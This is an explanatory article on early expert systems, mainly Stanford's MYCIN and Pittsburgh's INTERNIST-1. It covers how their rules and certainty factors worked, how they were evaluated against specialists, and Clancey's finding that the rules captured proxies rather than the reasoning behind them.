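# Expert systems whose rules captured proxies for expertise

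## What is an expert system, and what were its rules meant to capture?

An expert system is a computer program meant to give specialist-level advice in a narrow field, using knowledge that people have written into it by hand. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes them as programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems. They became recognized as a kind of artificial intelligence during the 1970s. Developers usually built one by interviewing a specialist, writing down what the specialist said as if-then rules, and having a computer apply the rules to new cases.

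On ordinary cases, the rules often led to the conclusion a specialist would have reached. But a physician who follows a rule usually also has some idea why it holds, when to break it, and what to do with a patient it does not fit. A set of rules can give the right answer without containing any of that knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the expertise was in the rules and how much they only stood in for.

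### MYCIN and its task

The standard example is MYCIN, a program that a group at Stanford University began building around 1972 to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. In the *Foreword* to the group's 1984 book about the program, Allen Newell calls it the "granddaddy" of expert systems, but adds that the group preferred to give that title to DENDRAL, its earlier program for working out the structure of chemical compounds. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote MYCIN for his dissertation. Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician, supplied the medical knowledge, and Bruce Buchanan brought ideas about rules from DENDRAL.

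*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the book's opening chapter, divides the physician's problem into four decisions: whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, which organism is causing it, which drugs might work, and which of those is best for this patient. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. So the physician has to infer the likely organism from early signs, such as its shape and how it takes up a stain, and from the patient's history.

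Many physicians prescribed antimicrobial drugs badly. In a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, cited in the chapter, a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged the treatment of 340 hospital patients on these drugs, rating 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. The builders wanted a program that could substitute for an infectious disease consultant when none was available.

### Rules, and the program that applies them

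MYCIN has two main parts, a rule base that holds the medical knowledge and a separate program, the inference engine, that applies it. Each rule links a premise of one or more conditions to a conclusion or an action. One rule in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reads roughly as follows: if the organism is gram-positive (it holds the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

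The 1975 version had 200 such rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. Nobody had to wire them together. When a builder added a rule, the system filed it under whatever the rule drew a conclusion about, and the engine could find it there when a case called for it. The engine itself contained almost no medicine. The group later took advantage of this with EMYCIN, a version of the machinery that other builders could fill with rules from other fields. (The separation was not perfect. The final choice of drug resisted being written as rules, and much of it stayed in ordinary program code.)

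The engine works mainly by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and searches for the facts that would settle it. MYCIN's goal rule, simplified, is that if some organism requires treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and pick the best.

1. To apply the goal rule, the engine needs to establish whether any organism requires treatment. It retrieves the rules that bear on this, one of which is that organisms associated with significant disease do.
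2. That raises the matter of whether this organism is significant. Five rules bear on it. Under one of them, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood, is probably significant.
3. No rule concludes anything about where a culture came from, so the program prints a question and the physician types the answer.
4. The engine applies the rule, carries the result back up the chain, and moves on to the next unsettled condition.

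If a condition turns out false, the engine drops the rule and skips any questions that only its later conditions would have required. Laboratory results are an exception to the general order, since the program asks the physician for them first and infers them only if the physician does not have them.

Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, from known facts to the conclusions that follow from them. MYCIN's builders avoided relying on it because, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, they did not want physicians to have to learn a special input language or guess which facts about a patient to enter. Working backward from a goal let the program request the facts it needed and accept one-word replies.

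A physician could also type WHY instead of an answer. The book's *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis. Question 35 was whether he had caught the infection in the hospital. In response to WHY, the program displayed the rule it was applying. It had already established that the meningitis was bacterial, that the stained sample showed no organisms, that the man had not had neurosurgery, and that he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in the hospital, the rule gave evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* at 0.75 and *Klebsiella* at 0.5. The session ended with a recommendation of ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses.

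### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules had been categorical, but Cohen and Axline hedged when they talked about infections, using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. To express this uncertainty in the rules, the builders used certainty factors, numbers from -1 (the conclusion is definitely false) to +1 (it is definitely true), with 0 for no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Every rule that weighs evidence has one, and so does every fact the program stores about a patient.

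The system calculates a conclusion's certainty factor by multiplying the rule's own factor by that of its weakest condition. For example, if a rule has a factor of 0.8 and its three conditions hold at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the conclusion's factor is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The system treats a condition at 0.2 or below as not met, a cutoff the builders chose by trial.

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the engine combines them as

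a + b(1 - a)

Combining 0.3 and 0.4 this way gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.3 and certainty, which is 1. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1, but it climbs quickly. Ten rules of strength 0.1 combine to about 0.65, which may be far more confidence than a physician would draw from ten weak pieces of evidence.

The original method of weighing conflicting evidence had to be fixed. It subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine favorable rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just under the cutoff. From about 1977, the engine divided the sum of two opposed factors by one minus the smaller of their absolute values. With this formula, the same evidence gives the conclusion a value of about 0.99.

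The certainty factors in MYCIN's rules are not quite probabilities. Some came from published statistics on disease, but the builders say that most combined how likely an organism was with how harmful it would be to miss. A rule about burn patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule can be good advice even if *Pseudomonas* is less common than the number suggests. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend a different method with a firm basis in probability theory.

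MYCIN's advice depended surprisingly little on the exact values of its rules' certainty factors. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. When they allowed only zero, one third, two thirds and one (and the matching negatives), the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the recommended treatment in one. With only zero, a half and one, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The builders explained that treatment changed less often because one drug covers many organisms. Ten cases is a small sample, but it shows that the program could keep recommending the same drug when its diagnosis changed.

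### How the builders got the rules

Physicians were not used to dissecting their own reasoning, and the builders found it "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew. The builders succeeded by going through specific difficult patients and pressing the physicians to justify each question they would ask and each decision they would make. These conversations produced what the builders called "nuggets", single inferences that a physician considered relevant, and each nugget became a rule. Shortliffe could then show Cohen and Axline, on a working program, what followed from the rules they had stated.

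Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering" for this work, and the person who does it is a knowledge engineer. *Knowledge Engineering*, the Stanford book's chapter on the subject, describes a loop in which the expert says what to add or change, the engineer changes the rules and reruns old cases to see whether anything broke, and the expert tries new cases until something goes wrong.

The chapter also reproduces an early session for entering a rule. The user types in plain English that a certain kind of organism, isolated from the blood, "is probably a Bacteroides". The program prompts the user for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user types 9, and the finished rule reads "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)". This replaces "probably" with a number that the engine will multiply and add.

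Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor for a new one, and some needed to know how a rule would affect the final result. The builders had initially assumed that an expert could write each new rule without looking at the others or considering how the engine would use it.

The group argued about this by email in 1976. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, had devised a scale of small certainty factors, in steps of 0.05, so that many slight clues would add up past the 0.2 cutoff. Clancey objected that an expert cannot weigh a clue apart from everything else about the patient. He suspected that Yu's rules were succeeding together to reach a conclusion that belonged in a single rule. Yu replied that the clues were independent. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without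 making Yu's system perform worse.

### The transfer view of expertise

The method rested on the assumption that expertise is largely a body of knowledge that people can move into a program piece by piece. The best-known advocate of this view was Edward Feigenbaum, who started DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduces him as "the father of expert systems". Work on DENDRAL had persuaded him and his colleagues that specialized knowledge contributed more to a program's performance than general problem-solving methods. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) therefore treats acquiring, representing and using experts' knowledge as important technical problems for the field.

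The Stanford group described knowledge acquisition as "the transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise" from a source to a program. They took this expertise to be a collection of definitions, relations, specialized facts, algorithms, strategies and heuristics (rules of thumb). If that is right, a program with a gap in its competence is missing some of these items, and the remedy is to get more from the expert.

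MYCIN's developers used the word "transformation" because they expected the engineer and the expert to misunderstand each other, and they thought the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice was probably inadequate for high performance. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether they were modeling how physicians think or how physicians ought to think, they said neither. They wanted decisions as good as an expert's that physicians could also follow, and they considered MYCIN's decisions excellent.

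### Proxies, and four places to lose something

A proxy here is a condition or criterion in a program that usually goes with what its builders want but is neither the thing itself nor the reason for it. MYCIN's rule about sterile sites uses one. Bacteria in a blood sample usually mean a real infection, because blood is normally sterile. But bacteria can also get into a sample while someone is drawing it, or later in the laboratory, so the condition can be true when the patient has no infection. The rule allows for this by concluding only "probably". A physician who relies on the same sign is also using a proxy, but has more to draw on than the rule does when the sign is misleading.

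Something can be lost at several points between a patient's recovery and a line in a rule base. Separating four levels helps sort the cases, though the division is not an established theory. The patient in the examples is invented.

1. The outcome wanted: a man with meningitis recovers, and the drugs do him no lasting harm.
2. What the expert decides: the specialist starts two antibiotics at once, before the laboratory has identified anything.
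3. What the expert says: when a colleague asks why, she answers that he caught it in the hospital.
4. What the rules encode: if the patient caught the infection in the hospital, conclude at 0.6 that intestinal bacteria are the cause.

The specialist may choose the wrong drugs, and then a program that copies her will copy the mistake. She may choose well but leave out of her answer how sick the man looked, which is what actually moved her. Or her answer may be complete, but the engineer oversimplifies it. These failures need different remedies, and more interviews will fix only some of them. Checking the program against specialists will not reveal a mistake that they share. Even the 13% and 66% figures that persuaded MYCIN's builders that physicians needed help are based on a panel of experts' judgments of the prescriptions, not on how the patients did.

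## How did MYCIN score as well as specialists, and what did the test measure?

The Stanford group formally tested MYCIN's advice three times in the 1970s, each time using the opinions of infectious disease specialists as the standard. In the famous third test, specialists from other institutions approved of MYCIN's drug choices slightly more often than they approved of those made by Stanford's own faculty. The two earlier tests explain much of the third test's design, because they left the builders unsure how to interpret the results.

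### Two tests on blood infections

By 1973 the group had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program. Cohen and Axline were increasingly impressed by its advice, but they had supplied its medical knowledge, and the group doubted that anecdotes would convince anybody else. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the group's 1984 book, reports that Shortliffe then asked five faculty members and fellows in Stanford's infectious disease division to review 15 cases. Each ran one case through MYCIN and then read printouts of the program's questions and advice for the other 14. They judged whether the program was right to recommend treatment, whether it had found and identified the organisms that mattered, and whether the drugs it recommended were suitable. They gave the program an approval rating of just under 75%.

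Nobody knew whether that result was good, because the builders had never measured how often specialists approve of each other's advice. They had hoped that a majority of experts would approve of the program's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and they seemed stricter with it than they would have been with a human consultant. They complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout, and wondered how the program could.

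In the mid-1970s, the group ran a second test with ten specialists, five of them from outside Stanford. It paid them a little and gave them the patients' charts. Some took more than a year to return the forms. Approval was again about 75%, although the builders had improved the rules considerably since the first test.

One evaluator commented that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and that a person would have to see the patient to judge. The builders treated this as bias against computers. It may have been, but the comment also describes a real limitation. MYCIN could take severity into account as a number, but somebody had to look at the patient to supply it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, reproduces a case summary that lists a woman as "4+ sick (on a scale of 4)".

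### The blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the third test, which mixed the computer's prescriptions, unlabeled, with those of human prescribers. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten patients with infectious meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, from the records of a county hospital. The ten had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case, and between one and three viral cases. The cases were difficult. In six of them, the smear of spinal fluid showed no organisms, so a prescriber had to rely on the rest of the clinical picture.

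The researchers ran MYCIN on detailed written summaries of the cases, which covered each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and time in the hospital up to the point of treatment. They gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, none of whom had worked on MYCIN. These eight could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. The ninth human entry was the treatment that the county hospital's physicians had given.

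Eight specialists at other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then received the summaries and all 100 prescriptions in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each was asked to write down their own choice of treatment first, then mark every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Either of the first two marks counted as approval. This produced 800 judgments, 80 for each prescriber.

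| Prescriber | Approving judgments (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
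| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, ten points below MYCIN. Yu and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the specialists rated all ten prescribers equally (p < 0.01). That is not surprising when one prescriber, a student, scored 30%, and it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. MYCIN led the best faculty member by two judgments out of 80. Those 80 judgments covered only ten patients, so one unusual case could move a prescriber's score by up to ten percentage points. It is safest to conclude that MYCIN did about as well as the faculty, which is roughly what its builders claimed.

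The last column of the table shows the results of a different test, whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible. MYCIN never missed a treatable organism, and neither did three of the faculty or the county hospital's physicians. Five of the seven misses came from one case of tuberculous meningitis, for which prescribers chose no drugs or drugs that do not work against tuberculosis.

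Evaluators did not always give higher ratings to prescribers whose drugs covered more of the organisms. Faculty 1 had the highest approval rating of any human despite missing an organism, while Faculty 5, who missed none, was rated below the resident, who missed one. In each of the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had recommended penicillin alone, which would have covered the organism, but evaluators had wanted a second drug to cover other possible organisms until the laboratory identified the cause. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, the evaluators split evenly, with four choosing penicillin alone and four adding a second drug.

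The number of missed organisms is a poor measure alone, because a prescriber can keep it low by giving every patient several powerful drugs. The county hospital's physicians had done something close to this, giving two or three drugs in eight of the cases, though one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight. Extra drugs can have toxic effects and lead to new infections, and this measure does not count either harm.

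### Why the program did well

Yu and colleagues offer several explanations. The rules covered meningitis in more detail than most physicians know it, and the program applied them systematically, so it could not skip a rare disease. For example, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis that a busy physician might miss. The rules also included findings from recent journals. For one patient, the recommended combination of drugs had so far appeared only in specialty journals, not in textbooks.

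The program could also handle missing findings. One patient had purpura (purple spots from bleeding under the skin), an important sign of meningococcal meningitis. If the examining physician had overlooked the spots, MYCIN would still have recommended treatment for that infection, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

These are real advantages, although a good checklist has some of them too. The choice of task also helped. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, points out that infectious disease therapy has a fairly small vocabulary and usually allows several acceptable answers instead of one right answer. Clancey and Cooper's rounding experiment also suggested that MYCIN could recommend the same drugs even when its diagnosis changed, so a test that scores only the choice of drugs can miss errors in diagnosis.

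### How much the specialists agreed

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the 800 judgments in 1979. He found that 53 of the 100 prescriptions were undecided, meaning that between three and five of the eight specialists accepted them. On average, two specialists agreed 59.1% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. That is not much better than chance. The specialists accepted the prescription in 428 of the 800 judgments, and two people accepting that share at random would agree about half the time.

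The specialists were not entirely consistent with themselves either. In 15 judgments a specialist rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in another 22 a specialist gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. Some had apparently marked prescriptions down for the dose, despite instructions to ignore it.

When judges disagree this much, everyone's score moves toward the middle and real differences between prescribers become hard to see. This partly explains why MYCIN and the faculty scored so closely. The test could still detect some differences, since the student scored well below everyone else.

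Disagreement among the specialists also limits how high any score can go. Letsinger worked out how each specialist would have scored on the same test by looking at how the other seven had rated prescriptions that matched that specialist's own choice. The average was about 70%, and four of the eight specialists scored higher than MYCIN. Even these scores may be too high, because the specialists could have read the ten prescriptions before choosing their own. MYCIN's builders had originally wanted 90%, which was probably unrealistic for anyone.

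### Peer approval and patient outcomes

The approval rating measures whether the program's conclusions match what experts would decide, not whether patients recover. The builders considered using patients' outcomes but decided against it, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others improve despite the wrong drugs. They also considered checking the advice against the organism the laboratory eventually found, but if that was a rare bacterium no expert would have expected, it is unclear in what sense the advice was wrong. *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out the standard they chose, which counted MYCIN's advice as correct whenever the experts agreed with it, even if they were all mistaken.

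These are good reasons not to judge one piece of advice by what happened to one patient, but much weaker reasons to ignore outcomes altogether. Over several hundred patients, much of the luck would average out, and a program that gave better advice than physicians were getting elsewhere ought to save some lives or spare some patients unnecessary drugs. The blinded test could not have detected such benefits because physicians had already treated all ten patients before it began.

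The written summaries made the test easier in a way the scores do not reflect, because someone had already examined each patient, noticed the findings and written them down, which is a large part of a physician's work. The human prescribers had to work without seeing the patients, as MYCIN always did. All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the test included no one with a different illness that resembles it. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as their main limitation. They add that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, but they give no scores for these.

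### INTERNIST-1 and the pathologist's answer

A test of another medical program used a stricter standard. INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh, attempted diagnosis across all of internal medicine. Its main medical expert was Jack Myers, a prominent clinician. Its knowledge base, like MYCIN's, was built by hand over years. The work took about 15 person-years, but the result did not consist of if-then rules. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe over 500 disease profiles, each a list of findings that can occur with the disease.

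Each finding in a disease's profile has two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has a 1 for suggestion, because many other diseases cause it more often, and a 3 for frequency, because about half of these patients have it. The program gives a disease points for the findings it explains, and subtracts points for expected findings that are absent and for findings the disease doesn't explain. It concludes that the patient has a disease once that disease has no serious competitor or leads the nearest one by at least 90 points.

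Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In this series, a physician, the discussant, reasons from the written case to a diagnosis, and a pathologist then presents the findings. The program received only the information the discussant had. A diagnosis usually counted as correct if the pathologists had confirmed it, whether or not other physicians found it reasonable.

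The cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 of them right, including 8 that it offered only tentatively. The hospital's own clinicians got 28 and the discussants 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the clinicians and the discussants each named 13. So its record was close to the clinicians' and clearly worse than the discussants'.

These figures come from 19 of the 42 cases the team reviewed. They rejected the other 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each, and the program cannot identify a disease it has no profile for. Miller and colleagues considered this the only fair way to test the program's reasoning. That is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well the program uses the knowledge it has. But a physician with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the disease is in the knowledge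 base, so the rejected cases matter to that physician too.

Because the pathologists had supplied an answer, the team could go back over each mistake and ask what had caused it. They blamed the knowledge base for some errors:

- Profiles were missing findings or contained incorrect numbers.
- The program had too little knowledge of anatomy. In one case it could not tell whether a mass in the liver or in the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis.
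- The knowledge base did not adequately represent how severe a finding or disease was. This caused two failures.

They blamed the program's methods for others:

- It could not reason about the order of events. The physician entered every finding in one list, with no dates.
- Its scoring method sometimes failed.
- It worked on one group of competing diseases at a time, and could not step back and consider a complicated patient as a whole.
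- It attributed findings to the wrong disease. This was the most common failure, with six instances.

One of these six shows how a profile differs from an understanding of the disease. A patient had low blood potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium is in the profile for hepatic encephalopathy, so once the program had made that diagnosis, it treated the potassium as explained. But low potassium helps bring on the encephalopathy. Something else had lowered the potassium, and the program should have looked for the cause. The profile mixed causes and effects in one list, so the program could not detect that it had reversed them.

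Miller and colleagues also found that INTERNIST-1 counted related findings twice. Patients with a certain form of the pigment bilirubin in their blood usually have it in their urine too, yet the program gave a disease separate points for each finding. Clancey and Yu had argued over a similar problem with MYCIN's small clues. Miller's team concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use and kept it as a research tool.

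### The hospital test that never happened

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* states that MYCIN never entered routine use. The group had planned to try it on hospital wards, hoping to show that it reduced the number of inappropriate prescriptions and the harm they did. That trial would have come much closer to measuring what they had built MYCIN to do, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, they never ran it.

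The builders say they stopped for reasons other than the quality of MYCIN's advice. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy, and physicians would have had to type in laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. Axline and Yu were leaving Stanford, money for adding more medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in fixing the weaknesses they saw in MYCIN's design. Active work on the program had stopped by late 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge out of date.

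The program's effect on patients is therefore unknown. Its builders attributed its disuse mostly to typing, time and money, so the disuse is not evidence that the advice was bad. But the blinded test did not measure the effect on patients, because no physician in it had to decide whether to follow the program's advice.

### The reasoning behind an acceptable answer

In Shortliffe's first test, specialists had answered questions about MYCIN's intermediate conclusions, such as which organisms it classed as significant. In the blinded test, evaluators answered questions only about the prescriptions. This kept the program's identity hidden and got the forms back in less than half the time, but the evaluators no longer saw how MYCIN had reached its advice. *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis* (Chandrasekaran, 1983) argues that evaluators need to examine a program's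 intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer. It also proposes measuring the structure of the program's reasoning to help judge whether the approach will still work in a larger field.

MYCIN's rating is decent evidence that it would choose acceptable drugs for similar patients described in the same way. It is much weaker evidence of competence, which includes handling cases unlike any seen before. If a specialist and a program both recommend penicillin, the rating will be the same even if the program has no way to detect when penicillin is a mistake. MYCIN's builders at first assumed that rules good enough to treat patients would also be good enough to teach medical students, but found this was false when they tried it.

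## What did MYCIN's rules leave out?

William Clancey's thesis project was an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. If people can move expertise into a computer piece by piece, they ought to be able to move it back out to students. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, recalls that he and Buchanan chose the project soon after he joined the group in early 1975. By early 1979 he had a working tutor, called GUIDON.

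Clancey expected routine engineering but ended up studying what MYCIN's rules contained. He concluded that much of the specialists' knowledge was either missing or hidden in the order of the rules' conditions, where neither a tutor nor a student could find it.

### How GUIDON taught

*Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes GUIDON's tutoring sessions. MYCIN first solved a case from its library of more than 100, recording the rules it tried and their conclusions. GUIDON then gave the student a short description of the same patient. The student played the consultant, requesting more findings and proposing causes, and GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. Separate tutoring rules determined when GUIDON would quiz the student, offer a hint or change the subject.

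GUIDON could infer a fair amount about a student's reasoning. In one session, a student suggested that *Pseudomonas* might be causing a patient's meningitis. Under MYCIN's rules, three findings supported this: the patient had a serious burn, had a low white blood count, and had caught the infection in the hospital. But the last two also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not mentioned, so GUIDON inferred that the student was probably relying on the burn.

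The tutoring rules also worked outside medicine. Clancey connected them to SACON, a rule base for structural engineering, and in about an hour had GUIDON discussing the shape of a floor section with a student.

### A reasonable answer marked wrong

In the session that changed Clancey's view of MYCIN, a student proposed *Neisseria meningitidis*, the cause of meningococcal meningitis, and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. This surprised Clancey, because MYCIN had a rule that *Neisseria* may be one of the organisms responsible if the patient is between 15 and 55.

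MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it could not apply the rule, and GUIDON rejected the student's reason. GUIDON could not tell that the patient's age was the evidence and that the other conditions had a different purpose. It would have treated any fact the student offered next as insufficient. But in a sample session from the 1979 article, where MYCIN had already settled the other conditions, GUIDON told a student that the patient's age did point to *Neisseria*.

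The student had probably thought of *Neisseria* after hearing the patient's age and some tentative signs of meningitis. Physicians often think of a disease from a few facts, then look for more facts to confirm it or rule it out. MYCIN had to establish that the patient had an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, before it considered any particular bacterium. It never kept a list of suspected diseases to test with further questions. GUIDON therefore had no way to recognize the student's approach, let alone judge it.

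Around 1980, Clancey went through MYCIN's roughly 400 rules to work out what each condition was for.

### The tetracycline rule

One of the rules he examined looks complete: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, fills in the steps between the child's age and the instruction:

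1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug deposits in the child's growing bones, through a chemical process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discolored.
4. Discolored teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should not give the drug.

Steps 2 to 4 appear nowhere in MYCIN. The program had the prohibition but no record of what it was protecting.

Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that may kill her, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to stop it. A physician who knows that tetracycline stains young children's teeth can weigh that harm against the child's life and prescribe the drug anyway. MYCIN could not make this comparison because it had no information about the staining. An expert who knew about the staining could have added an exception for life-threatening infections, but would have had to think of it in advance.

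Age is also a proxy in this rule, because the harm depends on whether the patient's bones and teeth are still developing.

Clancey thinks the specialists had a good reason to leave out the middle steps. A rule's conditions test for things that differ between patients, but the chemistry of tetracycline is the same in every child. In ordinary cases, the omission saves work and does no harm. There is also no obvious place to stop adding steps. An explanation of how the drug deposits in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, yet most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable.

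A false explanation can still help students. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that explanation, according to Clancey, but the rule still holds and the explanation still helps people remember it. The explanation would presumably be a poor guide to when the rule fails.

### The alcoholic rule, clause by clause

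The tetracycline rule has one condition. Most of MYCIN's diagnostic rules have several, and Clancey found that the conditions in a single rule could be doing quite different jobs. His main example is Rule 535:

If

1. the infection that needs treatment is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

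then there is evidence that the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The order of these conditions matters in MYCIN because the engine evaluates them one at a time, though it would make no difference in logic. Clancey calls the first three conditions "context clauses", and about 40 rules begin with the same three.

Clauses 1 and 3 make the program decide whether the patient has meningitis, and then whether the meningitis is bacterial, before it considers any specific bacterium. Working from general categories of disease to specific ones is a sensible plan, but the rule writers expressed it only in the order of the conditions. They also left out the classification of diseases that the plan follows, including the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

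**Clause 2** limits the rule to circumstantial evidence, meaning the patient's history and situation rather than organisms the laboratory has seen. If the laboratory has seen organisms, a companion rule applies instead and gives the alcoholism less weight. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) reports the same arrangement in 40 pairs of rules. MYCIN never stated the principle behind these pairs, which is that circumstantial evidence still matters once there is hard evidence, but matters less.

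Clause 4, the age clause, stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Clancey calls this a screening clause. Other screening clauses stop the program from asking for a white blood count when no blood count has been done, or about brain surgery when the patient has never had surgery. Those two are safe because they are true by definition. The age clause only reflects an assumption about how people behave, and Clancey suggests that such relations should have their own certainty factors. As written, the rule cannot apply to a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, although the medical reason for it presumably does.

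Clause 5 contains the medical link. *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat. Alcoholics may inhale their own secretions, which carry the organism into the lungs. From there it can travel through the blood to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's resistance to infection.

So only one of the five conditions is evidence for the organism. The patient's age was evidence in the *Neisseria* rule, but here it is included to avoid a silly question. Because MYCIN's format gave both age conditions the same form, GUIDON could not give the student with the 34-year-old patient a sensible answer.

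Clancey wrote a program to explain the 40 rules for inferring the cause of bacterial meningitis. It removed the context and screening clauses and matched the remaining conditions to a standard account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The vast majority of rules had only one condition left, which usually supported only one step of the account, so the reader had to fill in the others. For the alcoholic rule, the program could print that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth access to the lungs, but the reader had to know already that *Diplococcus* lives in the mouth.

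When more than one condition was left, the extra ones qualified the main one. For example, a rash of pinpoint spots normally suggests *Neisseria*, but leukemia can also cause such a rash, so the rule requires that the patient not have leukemia. A physician would recognize this as ruling out another explanation, but MYCIN's rule listed it as just one more condition.

The order of the rules had no medical meaning. In one consultation the program asked, in succession, about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, two throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns. Each question came from a rule about some organism, but the engine tried the rules in the order the builders had entered them, so the questions jumped from one organism to another and back. The sequence followed no plan from which a student could learn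 how to question a patient.

### Strategy, structure and support

To describe what was missing, Clancey used another rule with the same three context clauses. If the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the steroids rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* (0.1). He distinguished the rule itself from three kinds of knowledge around it:

- **Strategy** is a plan for which goals and hypotheses to pursue, and in what order. A physician might ask about steroids because she is looking for anything that would widen the range of possible causes.
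- **Structure** is the classification that connects the plan to particular medical facts. Taking steroids belongs with the conditions that make a patient a "compromised host", someone less able to fight infection. The three bacteria belong to a group called gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of meningitis.
- **Support** is the set of facts that justify the rule. Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can start an infection.

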